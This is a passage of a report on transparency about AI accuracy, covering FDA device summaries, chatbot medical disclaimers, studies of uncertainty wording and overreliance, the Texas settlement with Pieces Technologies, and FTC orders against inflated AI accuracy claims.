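The records also showed that in the first three months, Medicare's administrators had sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. They had not announced this, so a hospital or insurer considering the same vendors could not have taken the problems into account until the records came out.

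### How complete FDA summaries are

The FDA publishes summaries of the AI devices it authorises, but most of them contain little about the AI. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 devices on a 17-point scale, with points for reporting details such as the training data and the model's accuracy. The average score was 3.3. Nearly half of the devices had no reported clinical study, and more than half had no reported performance figure.

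In October 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, including one that calls for giving users clear information. Scores were 0.88 points higher after that, with a plausible range of 0.54 to 1.23. This increase is small, about 5% of the scale. It may also have had other causes, because the types of AI device on the market were changing and the study had no comparison group. A small effect is unsurprising because the principles weren't binding.

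A device with a low score may still work well, and its maker may have given the FDA or customers test results that don't appear in the public summary. The scores also don't measure whether buyers use the summaries. Researchers could test this by offering hospital purchasing teams the same device with either a full or a sparse summary and recording whether they buy it or ask for a local test.

### Warnings and disclaimers

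Chatbots now rarely include a warning in their answers to medical questions. *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released over several years. In 2022, 26.3% of answers to medical questions included a disclaimer, such as a reminder that the model is not a doctor. By 2025, fewer than 1% did. Among answers about medical images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025.

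It's unclear how much harm this decline has done, because the researchers counted disclaimers and didn't test how users responded to them. Chatbot apps may display a permanent notice that the AI can make mistakes, which a study of the answers alone would miss. The models also became more accurate over the same years, so some reduction in warnings may have been justified.

General warnings can help people recognise false answers. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people to rate answers that were accurate, slightly wrong or badly wrong. A warning about possible inaccuracies made people better at detecting the wrong answers without clearly lowering their ratings of the accurate ones. But the participants' task was to judge accuracy, so they were already looking for errors. Someone who wants to know whether to take a pill may pay less attention to the same warning.

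A warning can also change what people believe without changing their decisions to match. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed people fake videos of someone admitting to wrongdoing. Many who were told the video was fake still let it influence their judgement of the person's guilt, even if they believed the warning. Deepfakes differ from chatbot advice, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the result is a good reason not to treat lower trust as proof that a warning worked.

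A warning that appears on every answer also doesn't help people choose which answers to check. Suppose 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong. If a general warning leads users to check 100 answers at random, they will check about five of the wrong ones. If the chatbot instead marks 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones as doubtful, users who check only the marked answers will check 125, including 30 of the wrong ones. They check 25% more answers but can catch six times as many errors.

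### Stated uncertainty

How an AI words its uncertainty can affect whether people follow its answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in the title, participants had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seem to have improved because they followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

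This is better evidence than a survey of trust, because the researchers measured what people did with the answers. But stating uncertainty helps only if the AI is more uncertain when it is wrong. The chatbots tested on psychiatric emergencies were highly confident even when dangerously wrong, so displaying their confidence would have made matters worse.

The models' internal probabilities may be a better source. Steyvers and colleagues found these probabilities fairly informative and rewrote the models' explanations so that the wording matched the probabilities. People then estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot's developer could do something similar, but this would work only as well as the probabilities track errors on the questions users actually ask.

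Numerical confidence scores have a more mixed record. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had people predict whether someone's income was above $50,000, with advice from a model. Showing the model's confidence in each prediction led people to rely on it more when it was more likely to be right, but their decisions didn't become more accurate overall. This is probably because people were unsure about much the same cases in which the model's confidence was low, so they had nothing better to go on when they stopped following it. A doctor might benefit more from the same score, because they could examine the patient or order a test when it was low.

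### Making people think first

Some systems make it harder to accept advice without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. One made people decide for themselves before they saw the AI's advice, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw the advice and an explanation. They also liked the most effective designs least, which is a problem for a company that wants people to keep using its product.

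The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thought. If this holds outside the experiment, such designs will be least helpful to the users least inclined to check. Deciding first may also make little difference to professionals, since the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial benefited from AI whether or not they did so.

Reducing overreliance isn't enough if people also reject correct advice more often. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate numbers from images. Participants answered alone, saw advice from an LLM and then answered again. Some of the advice came with a disclaimer, some had its uncertain parts highlighted, and some left the final answer for the participant to work out.

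All three approaches reduced overreliance, but they generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the advice. People rejected more wrong advice and also more correct advice, which largely offset the gain. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting advice.

Such a tradeoff can still be worthwhile if following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might with a drug dose. For most everyday questions, people need help telling which answers to doubt. The most promising example with professionals is the trial in which traffic lights and accuracy ratings on ChatGPT's recommendations improved physicians' scores.

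### The Pieces settlement

The Texas attorney general's 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies was an early attempt to police accuracy claims about generative AI in healthcare. The Dallas company sold software that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff, and at least four large Texas hospitals were using it. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination" rate of less than one per 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals.

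A rate that low is very hard to verify. Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. At five minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours. Software could do most of the checking, but then the result would depend on how many errors the software missed. The claimed rate also depends on what counts as "severe", which a hospital couldn't know without the company's definition.

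The settlement addressed that problem. If Pieces advertises such a figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated or hire an independent auditor to support the claim. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses, the type of data behind the model and the product's limitations. These terms resemble parts of a model card and last for five years, so Texas will still require Pieces to disclose some of the information that HTI-5 lets other companies leave out.

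Pieces paid no fine, denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its error rate accurately. The California Department of Justice cites the case as an example of a developer "making false claims", but the settlement does not establish that, because no court ruled on the allegation. No published follow-up appears to show whether the hospitals changed how they checked the summaries, or how often the summaries were wrong.

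### Federal orders on accuracy claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also acted against AI companies for claims they couldn't support. In 2025 it finalised the four orders in the table.

| Company | Claim | FTC's objection | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | Its detector identified AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Independent tests found 53% on general text | Evidence for future claims, an email to customers, compliance reports |
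| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could do a human lawyer's work | The company had not tested it against lawyers | $193,000, a notice to past subscribers, evidence for future claims |
| accessiBe | Its tool could make any website meet accessibility guidelines | The tool did not do so | $1 million, evidence for future claims |
| IntelliVision | Its facial recognition had no gender or racial bias | The company lacked evidence | Evidence for future claims |

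Workado's case is the clearest example of an overestimate. According to the FTC, the company built its detector for academic writing but sold it for all kinds of text. If half of the texts in a test are AI-written, 53% accuracy is little better than a coin flip. A teacher or editor who believed the 98% accuracy claim might have accused many people wrongly. The email to customers could correct that belief only if they read it, and it would arrive after any accusations.

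These orders changed what the companies may say, but neither they nor the FTC's settlement with Evolv required anyone to measure what customers believed afterwards. Tesla dropped the name "Autopilot" from its California marketing under pressure from the state, but it isn't known whether drivers there now pay more attention.

Singer and Jenness's experiment gives some reason to expect such changes to help. Far fewer participants overestimated a driving system when its name and training materials stressed its limits instead of its abilities. But they were learning about the system for the first time. A customer who has believed an advertisement for years may be harder to persuade, especially if the product has seemed to work.

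The FTC can also reverse its orders. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because it considered the order an undue burden on AI innovation. That case concerned fake reviews, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that the FTC will stop acting against false accuracy claims.

The FTC could test the effect of future orders at little cost. When it requires a company to notify its customers, it could have the company notify a random half of them a month before the rest. A short survey during that month would show whether the notified customers expected less of the product or checked its output more.
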